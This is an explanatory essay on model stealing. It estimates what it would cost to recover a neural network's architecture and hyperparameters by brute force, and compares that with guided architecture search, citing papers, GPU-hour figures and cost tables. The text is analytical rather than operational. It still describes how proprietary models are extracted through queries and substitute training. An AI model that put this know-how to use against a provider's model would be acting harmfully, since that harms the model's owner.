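# The cost of extracting a neural network's architecture and hyperparameters by brute force, and why model stealing is hard in practice

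## What model stealing is and what the attacker does not know

In model stealing, often called model extraction, an attacker copies a machine-learning model that they can use but cannot see inside. Usually, a company trains a neural network at some expense, keeps it on its own servers and charges customers, including the attacker, for each prediction. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes the goal as extracting information about a model's architecture and parameters by submitting queries to it.

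A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored coefficients, adds up the products and applies a simple non-linear function before passing the results on. Engineers choose the number and kind of layers, and a training procedure then adjusts the coefficients until the outputs fit a set of examples. Customers who pay to use the network can't see its layers, its coefficients, or the procedure and examples used to train it.

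Two papers claim that the customer could not simply guess the network's design. *Cache Telepathy*, by Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, says that the multitude of hyper-parameters in a deep network "makes brute-force guesswork unfeasible", and that the range of possible designs keeps growing. *Stealing Neural Networks via Timing Side Channels*, by Duddu, Samanta and colleagues (2018), gives the same reason in nearly the same words. Both papers use the claim as a premise and go on to methods that avoid guessing, so neither tests it.

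Yan and colleagues describe brute-force extraction as a loop. The attacker sends inputs to the target model (the network to be copied) and records its outputs, picks a candidate design, trains a network of that design on the recorded outputs, and checks whether the result is accurate enough. If not, the attacker picks another design. Each pass can take hours or days for a large modern network.

Such work is usually measured in GPU-days, where one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for 24 hours. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017) trained 10,000 small digit classifiers at around five minutes each, which took 40 GPU-days. Duddu and colleagues mistakenly cite that figure as the time needed to search for the architecture of a seven-layer network. Oh and colleagues used the time to build a collection of example networks, from which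 a second model could learn to predict design features.

### Three parts and a behaviour

Researchers define "hyperparameter" differently. Yan and colleagues use it for the shape of the network. Duddu and colleagues also include the strength of regularisation, a setting that matters only in training.

CoCalc hosts the code of a classifier for handwritten digits. Its input is a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels. The first layer slides 32 filters, each 3 by 3 pixels, across the image, and a pooling step then keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 patch. A second layer applies 64 filters of the same width and height, followed by another pooling step. A final layer turns the remaining 1,600 numbers into ten scores, one per digit. The number, type and size of the layers, and how they connect, make up the network's *architecture*.

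*Training hyperparameters* are settings chosen before training begins. For this classifier they include the optimisation algorithm (Adam), the batch size (128 images per adjustment) and the number of passes through the training data (15). Dropout randomly switches off half of the 1,600 numbers during training and does nothing afterwards, so it could count as a training hyperparameter, but the code lists it as a layer and Oh and colleagues count it as architecture.

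Regularisation strength is the training hyperparameter that Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, set out to recover. Many training procedures look for the weights *w* that minimise

loss(*w*) + λ · *R*(*w*),

where the loss measures error on the training data, *R* penalises large weights, and λ sets the balance between them. With too small a λ the model may fit accidents of the training data; with too large a λ it may fit too little. Engineers usually find a good value by cross-validation: they split the data into parts, train on all but one, test on the part left out, rotate, and repeat the whole exercise for every candidate λ. Finding λ therefore costs far more than training once with λ known.

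The *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers that training produces. *Example CNN ConvNet* lists 34,826 of them for a digit classifier of this shape, including 16,010 in the last layer. The rest follow from the architecture. The 32 filters with nine weights and one offset each make 320, and the 64 filters that each span all 32 channels of the earlier layer make 18,496. An attacker who learns the architecture therefore learns how many weights there are, but not their values.

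An attacker may instead want to copy the model's behaviour, which is its mapping from images to answers. A network with a different architecture, weights and training history can imitate that behaviour. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) divides the whole field into stealing exact properties (architecture, training hyperparameters and weights) and approximating behaviour. This distinction matters for the claim about brute force because the number of possible designs is an obstacle mainly to an attacker who wants the design itself.

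### What a query gives away

An attacker with *black-box access* can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but cannot see its architecture or weights. White-box access means that the architecture and weights are known, and grey-box access covers everything in between. A *query* is one input and the output the model returns for it. Most studies measure an attack by the number of queries it needs, because providers charge for queries, limit them and sometimes monitor them for suspicious patterns.

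Answers differ in how much they contain. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, order them from least to most informative: the top label alone, the label with its confidence score, the scores of the few likeliest classes, the scores of all classes, and the *logits*, which are the raw numbers from which the network computes its scores. The conversion is the softmax function,

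score of class *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where *z*ᵢ is the logit of class *i*. Suppose that for one image only three digits are in contention, with logits of 4, 2 and 1 for "7", "1" and "9". The scores come out at about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A label-only service returns "7" and nothing else, so the attacker never learns that "1" was the runner-up. Full scores reveal that, but they still hide something: adding 10 to every logit leaves all the scores unchanged. Some services also return an explanation, such as a map of the image regions that most influenced the prediction, and Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, treat this as a further type of output.

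Training one model on another's outputs is also an ordinary engineering technique called *distillation*. Engineers use it to compress a large "teacher" network into a smaller "student". They often soften the teacher's scores first, by raising each to the power 1/*T* and rescaling them to sum to one. With a "temperature" *T* of 2, the scores above become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14, so the runners-up carry more weight in the student's training. Distillation commonly assumes access to the teacher's internals. When the student learns only from a finished teacher's outputs, the procedure is the same as training a substitute model (a network that the attacker trains to behave like the target), and the difference is whether the teacher's owner agreed.

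### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

The target is *f*, the substitute is *g*, and the *N* test inputs *x*ᵢ have true labels *y*ᵢ. The function 1[·] equals one when the statement inside is true and zero otherwise, and *f*(*x*) is the label the target gives to *x*.

Accuracy of *g* = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*g*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ]

Fidelity of *g* to *f* = (1/*N*) Σ 1[*g*(*x*ᵢ) = *f*(*x*ᵢ)]

Accuracy measures how well the substitute's outputs match the true labels, while fidelity measures how well they match the target's outputs, even when the target is wrong. Measuring fidelity therefore requires no true labels. *Functional equivalence* is the limiting case of fidelity, in which *g* and *f* give the same output for every possible input *x*, including inputs that no customer would send.

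Take ten images of digits and two substitutes:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True digit | 3 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Target | 3 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Substitute A | 3 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Substitute B | 3 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 4 |

The target classifies eight of ten images correctly. Substitute A classifies nine correctly but gives the same label as the target on only seven, so its accuracy is 90% and its fidelity is 70%. Substitute B gives the same label as the target on all ten, including the two mistakes, so its accuracy is 80% and its fidelity is 100%.

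The two measures constrain each other. If the target has accuracy *a* and the substitute has accuracy *b*, both are right, and therefore agree, on at least a share *a* + *b* − 1 of the inputs. Substitute A agrees with the target on exactly this minimum share (0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7). For two models that are each 99% accurate, the minimum is 98%, so they can differ on at most 2% of ordinary test images. They can differ more on strange or deliberately altered inputs, where neither model has to be right.

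Substitute B's perfect score does not establish functional equivalence either, because the table covers only ten images. There are 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images of this size, or roughly 10¹⁸⁸⁸, since each of the 784 pixels can take 256 shades of grey.

### What each prize is for

*In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) sorts attackers by motive. A thief who wants to stop paying for the service, or to sell a cheaper rival to it, should prefer substitute A, because the target's mistakes are of no use to a competitor. Someone doing reconnaissance for a further attack on the target should prefer substitute B, because that attacker needs to know the target's mistakes.

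The standard example of a further attack is the adversarial input, an image altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to cause a wrong classification. The most effective ways of making one require access to a network's internals, so an attacker can craft the image on a substitute and send it to the target in the hope that the target misclassifies it too. Partial knowledge of the target's design helps less than one might expect. Oh and colleagues attacked classifiers of everyday photographs. When they crafted the images against a mixture of network families, the targets misclassified 82.2% of them. When they first inferred the target's family from its outputs and concentrated on that family, the rate rose by 3.5 percentage points to 85.7%. When they knew the target fully, it rose by another 14.3 points to 100%.

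The design can also be valuable in itself. Jagielski and colleagues observe that finding a good architecture, training algorithm and settings often costs more than training the final model, and a competitor who obtains the result skips that work. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era (2026)*, a survey, similarly describes the target as a proprietary design that others can rebuild or improve. A new architecture may also be useful for a different task with different data.

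Model stealing does not always require the target's architecture. Many of the attacks on image classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues tabulate use a substitute model with a different architecture. Yan and colleagues' further reason, that earlier attacks on a model's weights and training data all required the architecture first, is therefore too strong as a general statement about stealing.

Stealing training hyperparameters has a more modest use, which is to save money. In Wang and Gong's scheme, a customer has a cloud training service tune and train a model on a small sample of the data, then works out the hyperparameter λ that the service chose. The customer then pays for only one training run on the full data, with λ fixed.

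### Why "hard" has several meanings

Matching the target's accuracy is the easiest of these goals, since the attacker does not have to reproduce the target's errors. The attacker needs queries, suitable inputs and computing time.

High fidelity is harder because training is partly random. Jagielski and colleagues trained substitutes repeatedly on the same labelled pictures of clothing, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The networks agreed on 93.4% of test images, 67.1% of adversarial images and 60.2% of random noise. Fixing both sources of randomness raised agreement on the test images only to 93.7%, because the graphics processor's arithmetic varies slightly from run to run. An attacker who knew exactly how the victim was trained would face the same limit. This limit is specific to the clothing task, where accuracy was about 90%. On photographs of house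 numbers, a substitute by the same team reached a fidelity of 97.6%.

An attacker who sees only a network's answers cannot determine its exact weights, even in principle, because many different sets of weights give the same answers. In a network that uses the common ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, doubling the weights entering a neuron and halving those leaving it changes no output. Reordering the neurons in a layer also has no effect on the output, provided that the next layer's weights are reordered to match. The 32 filters in the digit classifier's first layer have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orderings. The most an attacker can hope for is a functionally equivalent network.

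Jagielski and colleagues prove that there are two-layer networks, 3*k* neurons wide, for which the number of queries needed for extraction grows as *p*ᵏ, where *p* is the number of values each input feature can take. All the interesting behaviour of these networks is confined to a tiny region of the input space. With 8-bit pixels and *k* = 10, extracting a network only 30 neurons wide would take about 10²⁴ queries. These are worst cases built for the proof, and the same paper contains a working attack that recovers the weights of ordinary trained two-layer networks. The paper also proves that testing whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even given all their weights, meaning that no efficient general method is known. NIST misreports this as a proof that extracting a functionally equivalent model is NP-hard.

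Training hyperparameters are hard to steal because they are not part of the finished network. The numbers 128 and 15 do not appear in the digit classifier's calculation, so an attacker has to infer such settings from their effects on the weights or the answers. Wang and Gong assume an attacker who already has the training data and the learning algorithm, and who has either obtained the weights or stolen them beforehand.

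The claim about brute force applies most directly to the architecture, since the attacker faces a very large set of candidates and a training run for each. Even if the set were small, the attacker could not always tell from the target's answers which of two designs is the real one, because a network with an extra neuron that never contributes to the output behaves exactly like the network without it. The loop that Yan and colleagues describe stops when a candidate is accurate enough, so it can stop at a design quite unlike the target's.

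## How many candidate networks there are, and the price of trying them all

In *Cache Telepathy*, Yan and colleagues quantify the *search space*, the set of candidate designs an attacker would have to consider. Their targets are VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two widely used image classifiers.

### Counting the designs

The count assumes a fixed set of allowed values for each type of layer. A convolutional layer, which slides small filters across an image, can have any multiple of 64 filters up to 2,048, which gives 32 options. The filters are square and can be 1 to 11 pixels wide, so there are 32 × 11 = 352 ways to build one convolutional layer. A fully connected layer, in which every neuron receives every output of the previous layer, can have 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 or 8,192 neurons, which gives six options.

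VGG-16 contains five distinct convolutional layers, some of which it repeats. The choices multiply:

352⁵ = 5,403,974,828,032 ≈ 5.4 × 10¹².

ResNet-50 is harder to count because it has shortcuts, which carry the output of one layer past its neighbour to a later one. Yan and colleagues state, without a derivation, that there are *L* × 2^(*L*−1) ways to connect *L* layers. For four layers that makes 32. ResNet-50 has four distinct modules, and with four layers in each the total comes to

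(352⁴ × 32)⁴ ≈ 5.8 × 10⁴⁶,

which the paper gives as "more than 6 × 10⁴⁶". The formula for connections hardly affects the result. The filters account for a factor of 5.6 × 10⁴⁰ and the connections for only about a million. If any layer could feed any later layer, four layers would have 64 possible wirings instead of 32, and the total would grow sixteenfold.

Both counts assume that the attacker already knows how many layers the target has and what type each one is. Knowing the number of layers narrows the search far more than knowing their types. If the attacker has to allow for a sixth distinct layer in VGG-16, the number of candidates grows 352-fold, to about 1.9 × 10¹⁵. If instead each of the five layers could be either convolutional or fully connected, each would have 358 possible versions rather than 352, and the total would rise by only 9%.

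The count is also low because it treats the repeats of a layer as exact copies. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, and an attacker who chose each one separately would face 352¹³ candidates, about 1.3 × 10³³. Yan and colleagues also leave out pooling, stride (how far a filter moves across the image at each step), the activation function and all the training hyperparameters.

### From designs to dollars

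The cost of a full sweep is

total cost = cost of queries + candidates × GPU-hours per candidate × price per GPU-hour.

The attacker can train every candidate on the same recorded answers, and so pays for the queries only once. All other costs grow with the number of candidates.

Yan and colleagues suppose that training one network takes 2 GPU-days. At Amazon's price at the time, about $3 an hour, one candidate costs 2 × 24 × $3 = $144. They call the cost of the full search "unbearable" but do not calculate it. At $144 per candidate, searching the VGG-16 space would cost about $780 trillion, several times the world's annual economic output, and searching the ResNet-50 space would cost about $8 × 10⁴⁸. An attacker would on average find the right design halfway through the list, which halves these figures but makes no practical difference.

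Training many candidates at once shortens the wait but doesn't lower the total cost, and even a million GPUs would need almost 30,000 years to cover the VGG-16 space. Cheaper computing lowers the total cost only in proportion to the drop in price. For the whole VGG-16 sweep to cost $1 million, each candidate would have to cost less than $0.0000002, which buys about a fifth of a millisecond on one GPU at $3 an hour.

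The exact hourly price matters very little. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists a reserved B200, a recent Nvidia chip, at $10.58 an hour, which is three and a half times the rate Yan and colleagues used. But one extra layer multiplies the total cost by 352.

### Spaces small enough to exhaust

Brute force works well when the search space is small. *Whitening Black-Box Neural Networks*, the first version of a paper by Oh, Augustin and colleagues on digit classifiers, lists all the options used to build its collection of networks: four activation functions, two filter sizes, two to four convolutional layers, two to four fully connected layers, optional dropout and optional pooling. That makes 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 288 architectures. At five minutes each, one GPU could train them all in 24 hours.

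The list also includes three optimisation algorithms, three batch sizes and seven choices of training data (the full set, either half, or any of four quarters). These multiply the 288 designs by 63, giving 18,144. Trying them all would take 63 GPU-days, which a well-equipped student could manage.

The total becomes very large only when random seeds are included. A seed is the number from which a computer generates the starting weights and the order of the training images, and Oh and colleagues allow 1,000 of them per design. That makes 18,144,000 networks, which would take about 172 GPU-years to train. They call this intractable, which is why they trained only 10,000. (Those took 40 GPU-days, which is closer to six minutes per network than the five assumed here, so the real totals would be about 15% higher.) Whether the full set is intractable depends on the budget, since a cluster of 1,000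 GPUs would finish all 18 million in 63 days.

An attacker who wants only the design can ignore the seed. Recovering the exact weights requires finding it, and there are far more than 1,000 seeds to try. A 32-bit seed can take about 4.3 billion values, and trying them all for all 18,144 designs would take about 740 million GPU-years.

Two research teams have trained every network in a search space of image classifiers. They wanted to publish tables of results so that others could compare methods of neural architecture search (the automated search for a well-performing architecture) without training thousands of networks themselves.

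Ying and colleagues built the larger table, NAS-Bench-101, in 2019. Its designs differ in one small building block, called a cell. According to *NAS-Bench-1Shot1* (2020), a cell has at most seven nodes and nine connections, and up to five of the nodes carry one of three operations. Seven nodes in a fixed order have 21 possible connections, so without the limit of nine there would be 2²¹ × 3⁵, or about 510 million, ways to write down a cell. Applying the limit and merging equivalent cells leaves 423,624. Ying and colleagues trained each of these on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs, three times at each of four training lengths. *Omnipresent Yet Overlooked* (2025) gives the total as more than five million trained models. At 0.7 GPU-hours per design, the estimate in *Optimal Transport Kernels for Sequential and Parallel Neural Architecture Search* (2020), training every design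 once would take about 34 GPU-years.

Dong and Yang evaluated every design in a smaller space in *NAS-Bench-201* (2020). Their cell has six connections, each with one of five operations, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 designs.

At a uniform $3 per GPU-hour, a single pass over each of these spaces would cost:

| Search space | Candidates | Time per candidate | Total GPU time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
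| Digit classifiers, architecture only | 288 | 5 minutes | 1 day | $72 |
| Digit classifiers, with training settings and data | 18,144 | 5 minutes | 63 days | $4,500 |
| Digit classifiers, with 1,000 seeds each | 18,144,000 | 5 minutes | 172 years | $4.5 million |
| NAS-Bench-201 | 15,625 | 0.7 hours | 1.2 years | $33,000 |
| NAS-Bench-101 | 423,624 | 0.7 hours | 34 years | $890,000 |
| VGG-16 | 5.4 × 10¹² | 2 days | 3 × 10¹⁰ years | $780 trillion |
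| ResNet-50 | 5.8 × 10⁴⁶ | 2 days | 3 × 10⁴⁴ years | $8 × 10⁴⁸ |

A company could afford to run any of the searches in the first five rows. Brute force would also work in principle on the last two, but they are too large to search in practice. A real attack would be harder than the affordable rows suggest, because in both benchmarks the researchers fixed everything outside the cell and had the real training data. Someone attacking an unknown classifier would also have to guess the rest of the network, and would have only the target's answers instead of its training data.

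### One candidate at the scale of a language model

Brute force is unaffordable for large language models because training even one candidate costs so much. Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train on up to 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*. That is about 3,500 GPU-years, or twenty times the total for all 18 million digit classifiers.

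Rental prices for the H100 are public. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports two measures from mid-October 2026: an index of completed rentals at $2.74 per GPU-hour, and a median advertised rate of $3.53. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows $2.82. At the first of these rates, one training run of this size costs

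30,840,000 × $2.74 ≈ $84.5 million,

and at the advertised rate about $109 million. Someone renting 16,000 chips at once would negotiate a price of their own, so these are rough figures. They also cover only the final run, without staff, data or failed experiments. The same $84.5 million would pay for almost 600,000 candidates at the $144 that Yan and colleagues assumed.

Language models probably have far fewer plausible designs than image classifiers. Most build on the Transformer, an architecture published in 2017. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta chose a standard dense Transformer with minor adaptations, rather than a mixture-of-experts model, because the dense design trains more stably. A dense model uses the whole network on every piece of text, while a mixture-of-experts model uses only some parts of it on any given piece.

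An outsider could have guessed that much, but would still have needed to guess the number of layers, the width of each layer and the number of attention heads (the components that relate words to one another). With only ten plausible values for each, there are 1,000 candidates, and training them all at full scale would cost about $85 billion. Meta has published the design of Llama 3, but the same calculation applies to a closed model of similar size. An attacker could train smaller versions of each candidate, or train them for less time, which would cost much less but make the comparison with the target less reliable.

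### Guessing the weights directly

So far the attacker has guessed the design and left the weights to training, but an attacker could also try to guess the weights. Chen, Dong and colleagues treat the weights as a secret key in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. If a network has *m* weights and stores each as a 64-bit number, the key is 64*m* bits long and there are 2^(64*m*) possible keys. For the CoCalc digit classifier, which has 34,826 weights, that number has about 670,000 digits. Even the smallest network that Chen and colleagues mention, with 210 weights and 20 neurons, has 2¹³⁴⁴⁰ possible keys, or about 10⁴⁰⁴⁶.

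Many of these candidate networks are equivalent, because rescaling or reordering ReLU neurons leaves the outputs unchanged, but this shrinks the search only slightly. Rescaling removes one weight per neuron from the search, so a network with *m* weights and *n* neurons still has 64 × (*m* − *n*) bits to find. In the smallest network, that leaves 12,160 of the 13,440 bits. Reordering its 20 neurons saves at most another 61 bits, which is less than a single weight. Searching for approximate weights is also infeasible, since even four bits for each of the 210 weights gives about 10²⁵³ combinations.

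Nobody attacks a network this way. Chen and colleagues instead calculate the weights from carefully chosen queries. The 2^(64*m*) figure is a useful baseline for such methods, but it doesn't measure the work required by the loop that Yan and colleagues describe.

### Knowing when to stop

Even an attacker with unlimited money would need some way to recognise the right design, and the target's answers do not provide a reliable one.

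Yan and colleagues' loop ends when a candidate is accurate enough. Of the 10,000 digit classifiers that Oh and colleagues drew at random from their 18 million, 8,582 classified at least 98% of the validation images correctly. An attacker who required 98% accuracy would therefore usually stop at the first candidate, whatever the target's design. Any two of those 8,582 networks must also agree on at least 96% of the images. These networks learned from the true labels rather than a target's answers, but there is no obvious reason why learning from a target's answers would make wrong designs easier to spot.

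A stricter test that required close agreement with the target could reject the right design. Jagielski and colleagues' clothing classifiers, which differed only in their seeds, agreed on just 93.4% of test images. A 95% threshold would have ruled out the true architecture, while lowering it to 93% might have let in any number of others. Training each candidate several times and comparing averages would help somewhat. Ying and colleagues trained each cell three times to measure how much the results vary between runs, but doing the same would triple the amount of training an attacker needs.

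Different designs can compute exactly the same function, so even perfect agreement with the target might not identify its architecture. *OptiProxy-NAS* (2025) describes pairs of cells in the NAS-Bench-101 space that have different wiring or operations but perform equivalent calculations. Dong and Yang counted such cases in their own space. One of their five operations, "skip-connect", passes its input on unchanged, and another, "zeroize", effectively cuts the connection by replacing its input with zeros. Merging the cells that are equivalent because of skip-connect reduced the 15,625 cells to 12,751, and also accounting for zeroize reduced them to 6,466 groups. An attacker who knew the target's output for every possible input could at best narrow its design to one of these groups.

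*NAS-Bench-201* warns that numerical error may cause two equivalent cells to give different outputs for the same input, so a tiny discrepancy does not prove that two designs differ.

The grid for VGG-16 contains far more overlap than this. A filter 5 pixels wide can produce the same output as one 3 pixels wide if the weights around its edge are zero and the image has a wider margin. A layer can also have extra filters that the next layer ignores. VGG-16 uses filters 3 pixels wide throughout, and its five distinct layers have 64, 128, 256, 512 and 512 of them. Counting only odd widths, five filter sizes would work in each layer (3, 5, 7, 9 and 11), which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations. The layers also have 32, 31, 29, 25 and 25 options for a large enough number of filters, which gives about 18 million combinations. Together, these allow about 56 billion designs, or about 1% of the grid, that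 could reproduce VGG-16 exactly. Training is very unlikely to produce the necessary zeros, so an attacker would not end up with 56 billion perfect copies, but no set of answers, however large, could rule those designs out.

How much this matters depends on the attacker's goal. A competitor looking for a design that works can use any of the equivalent ones, ideally the smallest. Someone who wants to establish what a company built, for example to prove that it copied a design, needs evidence beyond the network's answers. Oh and colleagues predicted many features of a network from its answers far more accurately than chance, but such predictions are not proof.

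### What the attacker already knows

The figure of 5.4 trillion depends heavily on which values Yan and colleagues included in their grid. The grid starts at 64 filters per layer, so it excludes the CoCalc digit classifier, whose first layer has 32. If the attacker had to allow for any number of filters from 1 to 2,048, the five layers of VGG-16 would have about 5.8 × 10²¹ possible versions, roughly a billion times as many.

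An attacker can also reduce the number of candidates by assuming the network follows common design choices. Engineers usually choose powers of two for the number of filters, and odd widths. With six powers of two (64 to 2,048) and four widths (1, 3, 5 and 7), there are 24 options per layer and about 8 million designs, which would cost $1.1 billion at $144 each. If the attacker assumes that every filter is 3 pixels wide and that no layer has more than 512 filters, there are four options per layer and 1,024 designs, which would cost about $147,000. In most image classifiers, the number of filters stays the same or rises from one layer to the next. Only 56 of the 1,024 designs, including VGG-16, fit that pattern, and trying them all would cost $8,064.

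Each of these guesses could be wrong, and a cautious attacker would widen the list again. Still, most of the original grid consists of networks that no engineer would build. One, for example, has a layer with 2,048 filters of 11 by 11 pixels after another layer with 2,048 filters. That layer alone would have over 500 million weights, several times as many as the whole of VGG-16. The network would also take much longer than 2 GPU-days to train, so $780 trillion is too low an estimate for training every network in the grid, though a search limited to plausible networks would cost far less.

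A better estimate of the attacker's bill would be

expected cost = price per candidate × average position of the target in the attacker's list.

An attacker who knows nothing and tries designs in random order will search half the space, on average, before reaching the target. The large numbers apply to this case, but VGG-16 and ResNet-50 are odd examples of it because both are published designs. VGG versions have 11 to 19 layers, and ResNet versions have 18 to 152. Anyone trying to copy an image classifier would begin with networks like these, and could train a hundred of them for $14,400. If the target were among those hundred, the size of the full grid would not affect the cost of finding it.

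The argument is stronger for a company that designed its own network and published nothing about it. That design may be far down the attacker's list or missing from it, and because of the stopping problem, the attacker might not recognize it when they reached it. For language models, few attackers could afford to try even a short list of candidates at $85 million each.

Even so, brute force makes unusually wasteful use of training runs. It rejects a candidate that agrees with the target on 92% of inputs and one that agrees on 60% equally, although the first is a much better guide to what to try next.

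## How far guided search lowers the price

A guided search uses the scores of the candidates it has trained to decide what to train next. Engineers developed these methods for neural architecture search, but an attacker can use them too. Researchers have found ways to reduce both the number of candidates and the compute needed for each.

### Propose, train, score, update

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, set the pattern that later work followed. Their proposer, which they call a controller, is a small neural network that writes out a design one choice at a time. For each layer it picks a filter height, a filter width and a number of filters, and each choice depends on the ones before it. The search repeats four steps:

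1. The controller proposes a design by drawing each choice at random from its current probabilities.
2. A GPU trains a network of that design from scratch, with 50 passes through the training images of CIFAR-10.
3. The network classifies 5,000 images that it did not train on. Its best accuracy over the last five passes, cubed, is the reward *R*.
4. The controller's own weights θ move in the direction

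Σₜ ∇ log P(*a*ₜ | *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁; θ) · (*R* − *b*),

where *a*ₜ is the *t*-th choice in the design and *b* is a running average of earlier rewards.

The update makes every choice in a design more likely if the design scores above the average and less likely if it scores below. A single update doesn't isolate the effect of each choice, but over thousands of designs, the choices that keep appearing in good networks gain probability. Cubing the accuracy gives more weight to differences near the top. An increase from 90% to 95% raises the reward by 0.13, while an increase from 50% to 55% raises it by only 0.04.

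With four options each for filter height, filter width and number of filters, each layer has 64 possible settings, so a 15-layer network has about 1.2 × 10²⁷ possible versions, not counting shortcuts between layers. The controller trained 12,800 designs and found a 15-layer network with a test error of 5.50%. Another version of the search found a network that reached 3.65% after Zoph and Le widened it by hand, close to the best human designs of the time. Adding more layers would have enlarged the space enormously without requiring more training runs, because a guided search can stop at any point and return the best design so far.

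An evolutionary algorithm can replace the neural network as the controller. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) used one to find a classifier called AmoebaNet. The algorithm kept a population of 100 trained networks. In each cycle it drew 25 at random, copied the most accurate, changed one connection or operation in the copy, trained it and added it to the population. It then discarded the oldest network, even if that was the best one, which kept the search from settling too early on a few designs that had scored well by luck.

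### What the landmark searches cost

Zoph and Le ran 800 GPUs at once but didn't report for how long. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up from the same group, gives the search time as 28 days, or 22,400 GPU-days (a footnote misprints the unit as GPU-hours). The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives two weeks, which would halve the total. At $3 per GPU-hour, 28 days would cost $1.6 million.

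The follow-up needed less computation because the controller designed only two small cells, and the researchers stacked copies of them into a full network by hand. They also ran the search on CIFAR-10, then trained the winning design from scratch on ImageNet, a much larger dataset. The search for this network, NASNet, took 500 GPUs four days, or 2,000 GPU-days. Other papers give slightly lower totals. *SNAS* (2018), for example, lists 1,800.

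Real and colleagues found AmoebaNet in the same search space used for NASNet. Each experiment trained 20,000 small networks on 450 GPUs over about seven days. To compare methods, they ran evolution, reinforcement learning and random search five times each, which took about 47,000 GPU-days in all. Evolution found accurate networks sooner, but reinforcement learning caught up by the end, and both beat random search.

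Guided searches did not beat random search by much, however. Zoph and colleagues found random choice only slightly worse than their trained controller in the NASNet space, and concluded that the space was well constructed. If random sampling does nearly as well, good designs must be common there. That helps an engineer who needs any good design, but someone looking for one particular design has many more plausible candidates to rule out.

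All these searches trained each candidate separately and then threw its weights away. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) identified this as the step that used the most computation. Its method, ENAS, builds one large network that contains every candidate as a subnetwork. Each possible operation in the large network has one set of weights, shared by every candidate that includes the operation.

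Training alternates between two phases. First the program makes one pass through the training images, sampling candidates and improving their shared weights. Then it holds these weights fixed while the controller proposes candidates, scores them using the weights and learns from the scores. Scoring a candidate therefore takes only a quick run over some validation images, whereas Zoph and Le needed a full training run. Finally, the program samples several designs, picks the one that does best on a small batch of images and trains only that one from scratch.

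Every ENAS search took less than 16 hours on a single consumer GPU, and one of the search spaces contained 1.6 × 10²⁹ networks. The best CIFAR-10 network ENAS found had a test error of 2.89%, compared with 2.65% for NASNet, a difference of 24 images in 10,000.

DARTS, another weight-sharing method from 2018, drops the controller. It gives each option a numerical strength and adjusts the strengths by gradient descent, which also trains the network's weights. *Scalable NAS with Factorizable Architectural Parameters* (2019) ran a search of this kind directly on ImageNet in 19 hours with eight GPUs.

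| Search | Designs trained separately | GPUs and time | GPU-days | Cost at $3 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 12,800 | 800 for 28 days | 22,400 | $1.6 million |
| NASNet | 20,000 | 500 for 4 days | 2,000 | $144,000 |
| AmoebaNet | 20,000 | 450 for 7 days | 3,150 | $227,000 |
| ENAS | 1, after the search | 1 for under 16 hours | under 0.7 | under $48 |
| *Scalable NAS*, on ImageNet | 1, after the search | 8 for 19 hours | 6.3 | $456 |

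Within two years, the price of finding a good image classifier fell from that of a large research project to that of a dinner, even allowing for differences between the rows. The searches ran on different GPUs (Zoph and Le used Nvidia's K40, for example, and NASNet the faster P100), so their GPU-days are not strictly comparable. The last two rows also leave out the final training run.

Sharing weights between candidates makes their scores rough, because candidates that would use an operation differently must use the same weights for it. This matters more to a thief than to an engineer, since a rough score can separate good designs from bad ones but is much less useful for telling the target's design from a close relative.

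### Settings for language models

Developers of large language models can't afford to try out training hyperparameters at full size. They tune small models and extrapolate.

The largest published study of this kind is Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*. They trained 3,700 language models from scratch, using nearly a million GPU-hours, to learn how the best learning rate and batch size depend on the size of the model and the amount of data. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each adjustment. For most combinations of model and data they tried a grid of eight learning rates and eight batch sizes, each a fixed multiple of the one before. Their result, which they call the Step Law, is a pair of formulas:

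learning rate = 1.79 · *N*^(−0.713) · *D*^(0.307)

batch size = 0.58 · *D*^(0.571)

Here *N* is the number of parameters, excluding those that only encode the vocabulary, and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Batch size is also measured in tokens. Larger models need smaller step sizes, and the batch size should grow with the amount of data, regardless of model size.

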